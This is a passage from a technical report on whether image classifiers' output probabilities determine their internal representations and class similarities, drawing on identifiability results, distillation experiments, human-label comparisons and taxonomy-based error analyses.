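With N classes there are at most N − 1 independent differences, so the theorem applies only if the network has more classes than its representation has entries. Language models usually meet this condition. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of entries in its representation. Image classifiers often don't meet it. The ResNet50 that classified the elephant at the start of this report has 1,000 classes and a representation of 2,048 numbers, so the differences between its weight vectors cover at most 999 dimensions. Its representation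 could change in any of the other 1,049 or more dimensions without changing any of the probabilities.

### Why the angles remain open

Even when the theorem applies, it leaves out much of what people usually mean by similarity, because an invertible linear map can change distances and angles. Such a map does preserve whether a straight boundary can separate two groups of pictures.

Two networks can give the same probabilities for every picture even if the similarities between their class weight vectors differ. Suppose a network represents each picture with two numbers, and its weight vectors for "cat" and "dog" are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of similarity, is 0.71. If we multiply the second entry of every class weight vector by 10 and divide the second entry of every representation by 10, all logits stay the same. For example, a picture with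 the representation (2, 3) has a logit of 2 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". After the change, its representation is (2, 0.3) and the weight vector for "dog" is (1, 10), so the logits are still 2 and 5, but the cosine between "cat" and "dog" has fallen to 0.10.

Distances between the representations of pictures can also change without changing the outputs. Suppose the average representation is (0, 0) for dog pictures, (1, 0) for cats and (0, 2) for cars, so that dogs are closer to cats. Multiplying the first entry of every representation by 10 moves cats to (10, 0), which makes dogs closer to cars. If we also divide the first entry of every class weight vector by 10, the outputs stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the outputs alone whether a network represents dogs as closer in distance to cats or to cars.

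A second kind of change affects only the weights. Adding the same vector to every class weight vector shifts all the logits for a given picture by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it can change the angles between the weight vectors. For example, adding (10, 10) to the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises their cosine similarity from 0 to more than 0.99.

One way around both problems is to measure how strongly the logits of two classes correlate across pictures. The covariance of two logits is

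cov(z_j, z_k) = w_jᵀ Σ w_k

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation. Stretching an axis changes the weights and Σ in ways that cancel out. If the two entries of the representation in the cat and dog example are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the correlation between the two logits is 0.71 before the stretching and 0.71 after it. (Probabilities fix the logits of a picture only up to a constant, so one should subtract each picture's mean logit first.) The cosine between weight vectors equals this correlation only when the representation varies equally in all directions. But the correlation is really a property of the outputs, and it avoids the problem only by giving up any claim about distances in the representation.

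### When the outputs are nearly identical

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, so it matters whether the theorem still holds approximately. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it can fail, by constructing pairs of networks whose outputs are arbitrarily close in KL divergence but whose representations are far from linearly related.

In the first network, all class weight vectors have the same length ρ but point in different directions, and the representation of each picture lies closest to the direction of its own class. The second network uses the same directions but assigns them to different classes. Each picture's representation moves with its class, keeping its length and its angle to the class's weight vector. The logit of the correct class is therefore the same in both networks, but the classes have different neighbours. If "cat" is next to "dog" in the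 first network, "car" might be next to "dog" in the second.

If ρ increases in both networks while the representations stay fixed, the gap between the correct class and the others grows, and both networks give almost all the probability to the correct class. The table shows what happened when Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. Mean canonical correlation is a standard measure of how closely two representations are linearly related, and is 1 if one is a linear transformation of the other. The last column is a distance that Nielsen and colleagues propose for comparing outputs instead of the KL divergence.

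| Length of weight vectors, ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The KL divergence falls by a factor of nearly 10,000, while the representations remain almost completely unrelated.

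The reason is that the KL divergence gives very little weight to small probabilities, which contain the similarity pattern. Suppose that on a dog picture, one network gives "dog" 0.998, "cat" 0.0019 and "car" 0.0001, and another swaps the values for "cat" and "car". The networks rank the two wrong classes in opposite orders, but the KL divergence between their outputs is only 0.0053. As the first section showed, the divergence between the wrong-class distributions is multiplied by the total probability of the wrong classes. Here that divergence is large, at 2.65, but the total probability is only 0.002.

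In the constructed networks, the wrong-class distributions differ more as ρ grows, because the leading wrong class in each network takes a larger share of the wrong-class probability. The theorem therefore shows that similar predictions don't guarantee similar representations, but it doesn't undermine the use of wrong-class log-ratios, which would show that the two networks differ.

The same construction shows that in ordinary training, where each picture has one label, two networks can both bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations with no linear relation to each other. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has learned any particular arrangement of classes.

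### Distances that take small probabilities into account

The log-likelihood variance distance in the table compares log-probabilities, so a change from 0.001 to 0.0001 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 0.01. For each class, it divides the log-probabilities by how much the class's log-ratio to a reference class varies between pictures. It then measures how much the difference between the two networks' results varies from picture to picture, so a constant difference doesn't count. A second calculation does the same with pictures and classes exchanged, and the distance is essentially the largest value from either calculation.

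Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of the dissimilarity between the two representations is at most 2Mε, where M is again the length of the representation. Their measure ignores invertible linear transformations such as the stretching above, so even a dissimilarity of zero would not determine angles and distances.

The guarantee is also hard to use in practice. The dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That is 0.25 for a representation of two numbers, but about 0.001 for the 512 numbers in a standard ResNet-18. None of the CIFAR-10 networks that Nielsen and colleagues trained had outputs close enough for the bound to be informative. In experiments on artificial data with small networks of 16 to 256 units per layer, however, the distance and the dissimilarity tended to rise and fall together even where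 the bound was uninformative. Wider networks had more similar outputs, as measured by the new distance, and more similar representations.

A follow-up uses a simpler distance. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, subtract each picture's mean logit and take the root mean square of the difference between the two networks' logits. If this logit distance is d, then

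mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(M·μ)

where μ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary. With M = 10, μ = 0.5 and d² = 0.5, for example, the correlation must be at least 0.9.

The follow-up also shows how little a small KL divergence guarantees. If neither network ever gives a class a probability below τ, then

d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) · KL

For τ = 0.000001, a KL divergence of 0.0001 guarantees only that d² is below about 76,000. The bound still depends on τ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence.

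### Copying the teacher's logits

Distillation offers a practical test, because a student can learn either by reducing the KL divergence from its teacher or by matching the teacher's logits. Nielsen and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets, with five teachers and five students per teacher. The logit-trained students in the table minimised the squared distance between their logits and the teacher's.

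| Data | Classes | Length of representation | Student's accuracy: KL, logits | Mean canonical correlation with teacher: KL, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 7 | 2 | 99.9%, 99.9% | 0.58, 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50 | 48.0%, 49.3% | 0.52, 0.76 |
| SUB (generated pictures of birds) | 33 | 10 | 93%, 92% | 0.42, 0.99 |

Students trained to match the teacher's logits and students trained with the KL divergence had almost the same accuracy, but those that matched logits had representations much more like the teacher's. Each bird picture also has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour, and the teacher learned to predict both the class and the attribute. A linear classifier could identify the attribute from the teacher's representation 92% of the time, compared with 72% for students that matched logits, 6% for students trained with the KL divergence, and 3%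 for guessing.

The teacher has 33 classes and a representation of ten numbers, so its logits can determine that representation up to a linear map. The class logits therefore contained information about the attributes, even though the student received no attribute labels.

The KL divergence may not be the only problem. On the artificial points and the birds, the students that matched logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. The KL-trained students could therefore have come closer to their own target, and better training might have closed part of the gap.

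Nielsen and colleagues also point out that ignoring unlikely classes may lose the teacher's structure, while including them may pass on the noise in very low logits.

### A truck between different neighbours

In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a representation of only two numbers, so that every picture is a point on a plane. Pictures of the same class formed clusters, but the arrangement of the clusters differed between networks. In one network, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses.

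The two networks performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Trucks and automobiles were neighbours in every training run, which suggests that this link comes from the pictures, but the second neighbour varied from run to run.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks' outputs were far from identical, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. It shows that equally good networks can arrange classes differently, but not that networks that output nearly the same probabilities do so.

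The two-dimensional representation also makes such accidents more likely. When ten clusters lie around a centre, each has only two neighbours, so a class that resembles three others can't be next to all of them. In the 512 dimensions of an ordinary ResNet-18, trucks could be close to automobiles, ships and trains at once. The experiment clearly illustrates how neighbours can change, but it can't show how often this happens in networks of normal size.

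### Class weight vectors and mistakes

Two studies have directly compared similarities inside the network with its mistakes. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes. They measured the similarity of two classes by the cosine between their weight vectors, by how often the network confused them, and by their distance in WordNet.

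They turned each table into a graph that keeps only the strongest links. A clustering algorithm first divided the classes into groups. Within each group, they kept the fewest links that connect all the classes, choosing the set with the highest total similarity. They measured agreement between the weights and the mistakes as the share of links in one graph that also appear in the other. A looser version also counts a link if its two classes are connected in the other graph through other classes.

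Filus and colleagues compared the weights with WordNet by looking up the most specific category that contains both classes in each link. For "golden retriever" and "garbage truck", for instance, that is the very general category "whole", at the fourth level of the hierarchy. The average level over all links is the graph's semantic depth. Without clustering, it ranged from 7.08 to 7.64 for the eight networks, compared with 8.52 to 8.56 for graphs made from WordNet's own similarities.

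Filus and colleagues describe depths of 7 to 8 as specific. For animals, however, level 7 is "animal" and level 8 is "chordate", so an average of 7.5 doesn't by itself show that the networks link classes at a fine level. The clustering method also affects the score. DenseNet121 scored from 6.66 to 7.36 depending on the method, a wider range than the one between networks.

In networks with greater semantic depth, mistakes tended to match weight similarities more closely. This supports the view that weights and behaviour reflect a common structure. But this correlation across eight networks doesn't show that greater depth causes the closer match, although the paper's abstract suggests that it does.

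The larger comparison by Filus and Domańska gives a reason for caution about the weights. VGG19, an old design with modest accuracy, had the weight similarities that ranked classes most like WordNet. They suggest that its score may come from its unusual classifier, which has several fully connected layers. The cosine between weight vectors depends on how the last layer scales its axes, so two architectures can differ on this measure without their outputs differing in the same way.

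### How the match develops during training

*Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* tracked the three kinds of table through 400 epochs for six architectures. The agreement between weight similarities and mistakes peaked at around epoch 25, like the agreement between mistakes and WordNet described earlier, and then fell before settling. Four of the networks reached almost the same accuracy but differed in how well their mistakes matched their weight similarities, so accuracy doesn't determine the match.

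The later fall in agreement is hard to interpret. As a network improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so more entries in the table of confusions become zero. The weight table has no such zeros, so the agreement would fall even if the network's treatment of similar classes stayed the same. The paper links the lower values to the sparser tables.

A second measure avoids part of this problem by scoring each mistake separately. It ranks all classes by their similarity to the correct class and records where the network's wrong answer falls. A score near 1 means that mistakes go to the most similar classes, and random mistakes would score about 0.5. With the ranking based on WordNet, the score rose early in training and later settled at about 0.75. The scores based on the weights followed the same course, with a slight fall after the peak. By then, the remaining mistakes often involved unusual pictures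 or wrong labels, which similarity between classes can't explain.

As a check, the researchers trained one transformer with a learning rate too high for it to learn properly. Its mistakes were spread almost randomly through the ranking, as expected if the measure works.

In these networks, the average cosine between class weight vectors stayed close to zero after the first epochs. Adding a common vector to all the weights would push that average well above zero, so the result suggests that such shifts are not a serious problem in practice, though the axes could still be stretched.

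None of these studies used soft outputs. Two of them counted mistakes, and Filus and Domańska compared the weights only with WordNet and with the weights of other networks. A table of soft outputs would fill the gaps left by rare confusions, and there is a reason to expect it to match the weights fairly well. The centred table of mean log-probabilities described earlier has the entries (w_j − w̄) · (μ_t − μ̄), where μ_t is the mean representation of class t. If each class mean points in the same direction as its class weight vector, as it does under neural collapse, these entries are proportional to

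(w_j − w̄) · (w_t − w̄)

If a network's weights line up exactly with its class means, its outputs and weights contain the same table of similarities, apart from a scale factor. In real networks, how closely the two tables match depends on how well the weights and class means line up, which a researcher can measure before using one table in place of the other.

### Comparing soft outputs with representations

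Some research compares soft outputs with the last hidden layer, but for pairs of pictures or networks rather than pairs of classes. *Decoupling Semantic Similarity from Spatial Alignment for Neural Networks* (2024) tested whether, in several ImageNet classifiers, two pictures with similar representations also get similar probabilities. It measured the difference between probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. When it measured similarity between representations by cosines or inner products, pictures with more similar representations had a lower divergence in every architecture tested. With another common measure, which decreases with distance, the relation was sometimes reversed.

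*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for measures of representational similarity, trains networks that differ only in their random seed and tests whether pairs with more similar representations also have more similar soft outputs. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), the benchmark mainly uses the final hidden layer because this layer feeds directly into the classifier.

The results depend heavily on the measure of similarity. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that the best measure on average in this test counts how many of a picture's nearest neighbours are the same in two networks. But that measure's rank ranged from 1 to 18 across combinations of network and data. A researcher who finds that similar outputs go with similar representations for one combination therefore can't assume that the same measure will show this for another.

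The Jensen-Shannon divergence also reveals little about wrong classes. Suppose two dog pictures both get 0.99 for "dog", and the remaining 0.01 all goes to "cat" for one and "truck" for the other. The divergence is about 0.007, out of a possible 0.69. In both kinds of test, agreement could come almost entirely from the top class, since dog pictures may be represented alike and all get a high probability for "dog". A more relevant test would use pairs of pictures from the same class and compare only their wrong-class distributions.

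### Earlier layers

The theorem on identical outputs covers only the layer just before the logits. Nielsen and colleagues point out that extending it to earlier layers would require new identifiability results, which remain an open problem. The outputs are likely to reveal much less about those layers, since later layers can undo almost any rearrangement of an earlier one.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the answer for two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁x is the hidden representation. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels it out.

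Braun and colleagues showed how much a network's hidden representations can vary while its outputs stay the same. In their task, a network learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly but arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. The outputs reproduce the hierarchy exactly, but the similarities between items in the hidden layer are unrelated to it.

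Braun and colleagues then did something similar with a non-linear network trained on MNIST, adjusting its hidden layer until the activations for 1,024 training pictures together resembled an image of two elephants. The predicted class of every training picture stayed the same, but the probabilities could change. They also changed the hidden similarities without altering any output. One method adds hidden units that respond to the input in arbitrary ways but have a weight of zero on the next layer. For example, adding a thousand such units that detect background colour would make pictures with the same background more alike in the hidden layer without changing any probability.

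These networks show what is possible, but not what training usually produces. The MNIST network started with small weights, and its hidden layer grouped the digits by class until Braun and colleagues altered the network. Their theory of two-layer linear networks offers a possible explanation. Among all such networks that solve a task, those with the smallest total squared weights have the same hidden representation up to rotation and reflection, which preserve all angles and distances. Weight decay favours small weights, so it may rule out many of the hidden representations that could produce the same outputs.

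The hidden-layer similarities still depend on the choice of penalty. Minimising the size of the hidden activations and the second layer's weights also gives unique similarities, but they generally differ from those of the network with the smallest total weights. In the hierarchy task, minimising activations and second-layer weights gives similarities that reflect only the hierarchy, while minimising total weights mixes the hierarchy with similarities between the inputs. Two networks can therefore have the same outputs and equally orderly hidden layers but differ in which items they represent as alike.

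Braun and colleagues prove that a linear network can have low error on new data or resist noise in its inputs without its hidden layer reflecting the task, but the hidden layer must reflect the task for the network to resist small random changes in its weights. In the MNIST experiments, most of the altered networks were as accurate as the originals but lost accuracy faster when the researchers added noise to the weights. Adding noise to the weights can therefore provide evidence about the hidden layers that the original outputs don't.

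The outputs can also change while the hidden layers stay the same. When Hinton and his co-authors raised the bias for "3" in a student network trained without any 3s, many of its answers changed, but its hidden representation of each picture did not. A researcher who wants to know whether an early layer already groups dogs with cats has to record that layer's activations, because the same output probabilities are compatible with either answer.

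## What kind of similarity is it: appearance, meaning or shared surroundings?

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 tend to link birds with airplanes. The link appears in both Xu and colleagues' maps of individual pictures and Adelöw and colleagues' class averages. It could come from their appearance, since both have wings, from what they do, since both fly, or from the sky behind them. Networks trained on the same pictures could all learn the link for any of these reasons, so finding it in many networks doesn't show which reason is right.

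### Comparing networks with people

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR10H, the collection of about 51 human labels per picture mentioned earlier. To create it, 2,571 people each sorted 200 CIFAR-10 test pictures into the ten classes. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so even people are sometimes unsure. If 41 people choose "cat" and ten choose "dog", the vote shares are 0.80 and 0.20, and we can compare these with the probabilities a network gives for the same picture.

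Peterson and his co-authors made this comparison with the cross-entropy, −Σ v_j ln p_j, where v_j is the share of votes for class j. A lower value means a closer match, and the lowest possible value is the entropy of the votes. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports an average vote entropy of 7.5% of the maximum, which is about 0.17. Eight networks trained on ordinary labels scored between 0.46 and 0.82, and the average of their predictions scored 0.41.

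These scores don't show that the networks rank the wrong classes differently from people, because overconfidence also raises the cross-entropy. Suppose 80% of people vote "cat" and 20% vote "dog". A network that gives "cat" 0.99, "dog" 0.009 and "truck" 0.001 ranks the classes in the same order as the votes but scores 0.95. A network that gives "cat" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each scores 0.64, which is better because lower is better, even though it doesn't rank "dog" above "truck".

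In a further experiment, Peterson and colleagues continued training the networks on 9,000 of the test pictures and tested them on the other 1,000, repeating this with different splits until every picture had been used for testing. The training targets they tried included mixup, which blends random pairs of pictures and their labels, and a version that replaced each label with the average human votes for its class. The table gives the cross-entropy with the human votes for four of the networks.

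| Network | Before further training | Ordinary labels | Mixup | Average votes for the class | Votes for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| PyramidNet | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Training on the class averages brought the networks closer to the human votes, but some of this gain probably came from softer targets, because mixup worked better than the class averages for DenseNet even though it contains no information about which classes are alike. Training on the votes for each picture worked best for all four networks, which suggests that people see resemblances in individual pictures that networks don't learn from single labels.

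Human votes can also help by correcting wrong labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) used MNIST and a synthetic variant of it to separate this effect from the effect of soft labels. Networks trained on human soft labels still reproduced human uncertainty, while those trained on synthetic soft labels did not.

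For whole classes, networks and people agree fairly well. According to Singh and Pakrashi, people who disagree about a CIFAR-10 picture tend to split between related classes, such as deer and horse or cat and dog. Confusing cats and dogs accounted for 22% of the mistakes made by the VGG16 network described earlier. Singh and Pakrashi also compared eight networks from three families and found that they disagreed most about the same classes as people did.

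The agreement is weaker for individual pictures. The rank correlation between the entropy of a network's output and the entropy of the human votes was only 0.24 to 0.35 across the eight networks. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) found no clear correlation in a similar test, although training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10H raised the correlation to 0.34. Both studies measure how uncertain a network is, but not which wrong class it favours.

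Singh and Pakrashi emphasise another result, that all eight networks chose the same class for 50.4% of the pictures even though people disagreed about them. This figure exaggerates the gap between networks and people, because one dissenting vote out of about 51 counts as disagreement. If each person had a 1% chance of clicking the wrong label by accident, about 40% of perfectly clear pictures would have at least one dissenting vote.

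The training objective may explain part of the gap. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the same architecture on different mixtures of predicting the label and modelling the pictures themselves. Networks trained only to predict labels showed too little of the graded uncertainty in the human votes. Networks matched the votes best when modelling the pictures had a weight of 0.8. The paper treats 0.55, the cross-entropy between separate groups of people, as the best a network could do. That can't be the limit if both papers calculate cross-entropy the same way, because the average of Peterson's eight networks had already reached 0.41.

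A better test of the wrong classes would be to turn the votes into a human confusion matrix and correlate it with that of a network. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) describes such a comparison, using the networks' errors and Spearman's rank correlation. This comparison should also leave out the target classes.

Even this test can't cover clear pictures, because when everyone chooses the same class, their votes don't rank the wrong classes any more than ordinary labels do. Peterson and his colleagues found most of the human uncertainty in about 30% of the pictures. For the rest, researchers need a different kind of judgement, such as which of three pictures people think is the odd one out.

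### Distance in a taxonomy

A taxonomy can rank wrong classes even when nobody would confuse them with the correct one. One way to compare two classes is to find the most specific WordNet category that contains both, as Filus and colleagues did for semantic depth, and count how far up the tree it is. For two breeds of dog, that category is low in the tree, while for a dog and a truck it is near the top.

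Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, used this height to measure the severity of networks' mistakes on ImageNet. Newer networks made far fewer mistakes than older ones, but their mistakes were about as severe. The newer networks may still have improved at recognising related classes, because their remaining mistakes may be those caused by unusual pictures or wrong labels, as in the training experiments described earlier.

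Classes further down a network's ranking also tend to be more distant relatives of the target. Bertinetto and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on 1,010 species arranged in an eight-level taxonomy, and measured how many levels up each predicted class first shares an ancestor with the target. The average was 1.91 levels for the five most probable classes and 2.87 for the 20 most probable. These averages count the target itself as zero. Without it, the average is at most 2.39 for the top five and at least 2.87 for the top 20.

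They also trained networks on soft labels derived from the taxonomy, which gave each wrong class a probability proportional to exp(−βd), where d is the class's height divided by the height of the whole tree. With β = 30, the average height for the top 20 classes fell from 2.87 to 2.29, while the error rate stayed at 44.0%. So a network's ranking of the wrong classes can change considerably while its accuracy stays the same.

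Making the mistakes themselves less severe was harder. With β = 10, the average height of the mistakes fell from 2.43 to 2.10, but the error rate rose to 55.5%. When Bertinetto and his co-authors shuffled the taxonomy at random, networks trained on the shuffled version were much worse at keeping their mistakes within its groups. This suggests that the real taxonomy partly follows visual similarity, which makes it easier for a network to learn.

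The match is only partial because a taxonomy groups things by kind, and things of different kinds can look alike. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) gives the example of a mixing bowl that a network mistook for eggnog after a small change to the picture. Eggnog is a drink, but photographs of it usually show a bowl-like container. A network that gives "eggnog" a high probability for a bowl has learned a real visual similarity, even though WordNet places the two far apart.

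DeepFool, the method that produced this mistake, looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes the network choose another class. Mopuri and colleagues applied it to 10,000 correctly classified pictures and four networks. In almost every case, the network's first and second choices swapped places. So the second choice is usually the class that the network can be made to choose with the least change to the pixels. But such changes are often too small for people to notice, so this kind of closeness isn't the same as looking alike to a person.

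Even a measure based on pictures can differ from the similarities a classifier uses. In the pasted-object experiments of *How Far Is Too Far?*, accuracy fell as the object and background classes became less similar according to classifiers' weight vectors. When similarity was measured by WordNet distance instead, accuracy first fell and then rose as the classes became less similar.

The DINOv2 table described earlier came from the weight vectors of a newly trained last layer. The researchers also used the same network's features to compare pictures directly, with 50 per class. When pairs were ranked by their weight vectors, accuracy was 10.2 percentage points lower for the least similar pairs than for the most similar. When they were ranked by the closest matches between pictures, accuracy was 2.2 points higher for the least similar pairs. A last layer gives weight to features that separate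 the classes, while a direct comparison counts every feature the pictures share. Whether two classes look alike is therefore a separate question from whether the classifier treats them alike, even when both are measured with the same features.

### Overlapping labels and extra objects

Some classes counted as wrong get a high probability because they also fit the picture. The elephant picture at the start of this report gets 0.112 for "tusker", an animal with tusks. An Indian elephant can be a tusker, so this probability may reflect overlapping names rather than a resemblance between two kinds of animal. ImageNet also has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If two classes cover the same pictures and annotators choose between them more or less at random, the best a network can do is give each about half the probability.

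A picture can also contain two things that both have a class. A picture of a dog with a tennis ball may get a high probability for "tennis ball", though dogs don't look like tennis balls. *How Far Is Too Far?* gives an extreme example, using pictures with an object pasted in. In some of them, an image transformer chose the wrong class even though many of the 196 patches into which it divides a picture pointed to the right one. The pasted object's class was still among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases, typically in second place, so the runner-up was typically an object in the picture.

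Label errors can also create a link between two classes. Suppose 2% of the training pictures labelled "deer" actually show horses, both classes have the same number of pictures, and there are no other errors. About one in 50 horse pictures then has the label "deer", so a network that matches these frequencies will give "deer" a probability of about 0.02 on clear pictures of horses, far more than most wrong classes get.

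Such errors may also pass human judgements of similarity on to the network. If annotators confuse deer with horses more often than with trucks, the frequencies of their mistakes rank the wrong classes, even though no single label does. Label errors make it harder to tell what a network learned from the pictures alone, but they can't fully explain graded similarity, since the artificial colour-and-shape languages described earlier produced it without any such errors.

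Researchers can repeat the analysis on pictures that people find unambiguous. In CIFAR10H, all annotators agreed on the label for 3,565 of the 10,000 test pictures. If a network still links deer with horses on these, ambiguous test pictures can't be the reason, though errors in the training labels still could be. For ImageNet, annotators would need to list every class that applies to each picture, so that researchers could leave out pictures with more than one.

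### The background

Two classes can also share a setting. *How Far Is Too Far?* tested how much networks learn from the setting alone by removing the main object from 1,137 ImageNet pictures and filling the gap to match its surroundings. Six representative networks still named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

When networks guessed wrong, they often chose a class similar to that of the missing object. Across 35 networks, 25.5% of the wrong guesses were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, compared with 2.9% when the researchers shuffled the correct classes among the backgrounds. For some other wrong guesses, the networks named the scene itself, such as "seashore" for a coast or "valley" for mountains.

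The result shows that similar classes tend to have similar backgrounds, but not how much of their similarity comes from those backgrounds. The researchers judged which classes were similar from the weight vectors of ordinary classifiers, which had learned from pictures with backgrounds. Two fish classes could therefore count as similar because of the fins, the surrounding water, or both.

In the opposite test, the researchers cut objects out of their backgrounds and placed them on plain black, plain white or random noise. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points and was nearly the same on all three new backgrounds. Networks therefore rely mainly on the object, although part of the drop could come from how unusual the cut-out pictures look.

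These two controls could help explain the link between birds and airplanes. A researcher would measure the mean log-ratio of "bird" to "frog" for three versions of airplane pictures: the original, the airplane alone, and the sky alone. Suppose the log-ratio is 4 for the originals. If it stays near 4 for the airplane alone and drops to about zero for the sky alone, the link comes from the airplane. The reverse result would suggest that it comes from the sky. The two values need not add up to 4, because a network can respond differently to a combination than to its parts.

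How the object is removed matters. If an airplane is painted over with a black patch of the same shape, the network may still recognise its outline. Automatic filling can also leave parts of the object behind, so the researchers checked every filled picture by eye. Another test is to paste the airplane onto grass, which removes the usual background as a clue.

Even if the link comes from the object, it may not come from the features people would notice. A common test uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People go by shape about 96% of the time, according to Chang Ortega and colleagues, while ordinary classifiers often go by texture. The best of their networks trained on both goals classified by shape close to 70% of the time, well above AlexNet and ResNet-50. A network may therefore treat two classes as similar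 because both have fur or metal surfaces, even if their shapes are quite different.

### How much of the pattern is learned?

Boots resemble shoes before any network has processed them, because the pictures have similar pixels. A very simple classifier might therefore produce part of the same pattern. Suppose a classifier sees only how blue a picture is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives each class the logit

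z_j = −(x − m_j)² / (2s²)

where x is the blueness of the picture, m_j the average blueness of class j, and s the typical spread within a class. Let the averages be 0.7 for airplanes, 0.6 for birds and 0.3 for frogs, with s = 0.1. For an airplane picture with a blueness of 0.7, the logit is −0.5 for "bird" and −8 for "frog", so "bird" is about 1,800 times as probable. The classifier has produced a strong link between airplanes and birds without detecting a single wing.

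Handwritten digits show a similar effect. *Few-Shot Learning of a Graph-Based Neural Network Model Without Backpropagation* (2025) describes a classifier that represents digits by structural features such as corners and contours, and learns without the usual method of adjusting a network's weights. It classified 152 images of 2 as 3 and 118 images of 7 as 1, but only 48 images of 6 as 9. The resemblance between 2 and 3, one of the best-known examples of dark knowledge, is therefore partly present in the shapes of the digits. However, the classifier's designers chose which features it would use, so this isn't a test on raw pixels.

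Comparing the trained network with simpler ones on the same test pictures would show what training added. The simpler networks need at least their last layer trained on the labels, because a completely untrained network's outputs have only a random connection to the class names.

| Baseline | What it would mean if the baseline had the same similarities |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on raw pixels | Colours and their rough positions are enough to produce the pattern |
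| Random lower layers with a trained last layer | The architecture produces the pattern without learned features |
| Lower layers trained without labels, with a trained last layer | A network can learn the necessary features from pictures alone |

Centred tables of mean log-probabilities that leave out the target classes suit this comparison best, because a linear classifier on pixels is usually much less confident than a deep network.

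A partial correlation can then show whether the trained network matches human judgements better than the pixels alone would explain. Let r_NH be the correlation between the network's table and a table of human judgements, r_NP that between the network's table and the pixel classifier's, and r_HP that between the human table and the pixel classifier's. The correlation between the network and people, after removing what both share with the pixels, is

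(r_NH − r_NP·r_HP) / √((1 − r_NP²)(1 − r_HP²))

Suppose r_NH is 0.7. If r_NP is 0.5 and r_HP is 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.63, so the pixels explain little of the agreement. If r_NP and r_HP are both 0.8, the partial correlation falls to 0.17, and most of the agreement could come from simple features of the pictures. With ten classes, each table has only 90 entries for wrong classes, so a few pairs can noticeably change the result.

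Even if the partial correlation were low, the network could have learned something beyond the pixels. It could recognise wings, for example, and still rank the classes in the same order as a classifier that uses only the blue sky. Telling the two classifiers apart would require testing both on altered pictures, such as an airplane on grass.
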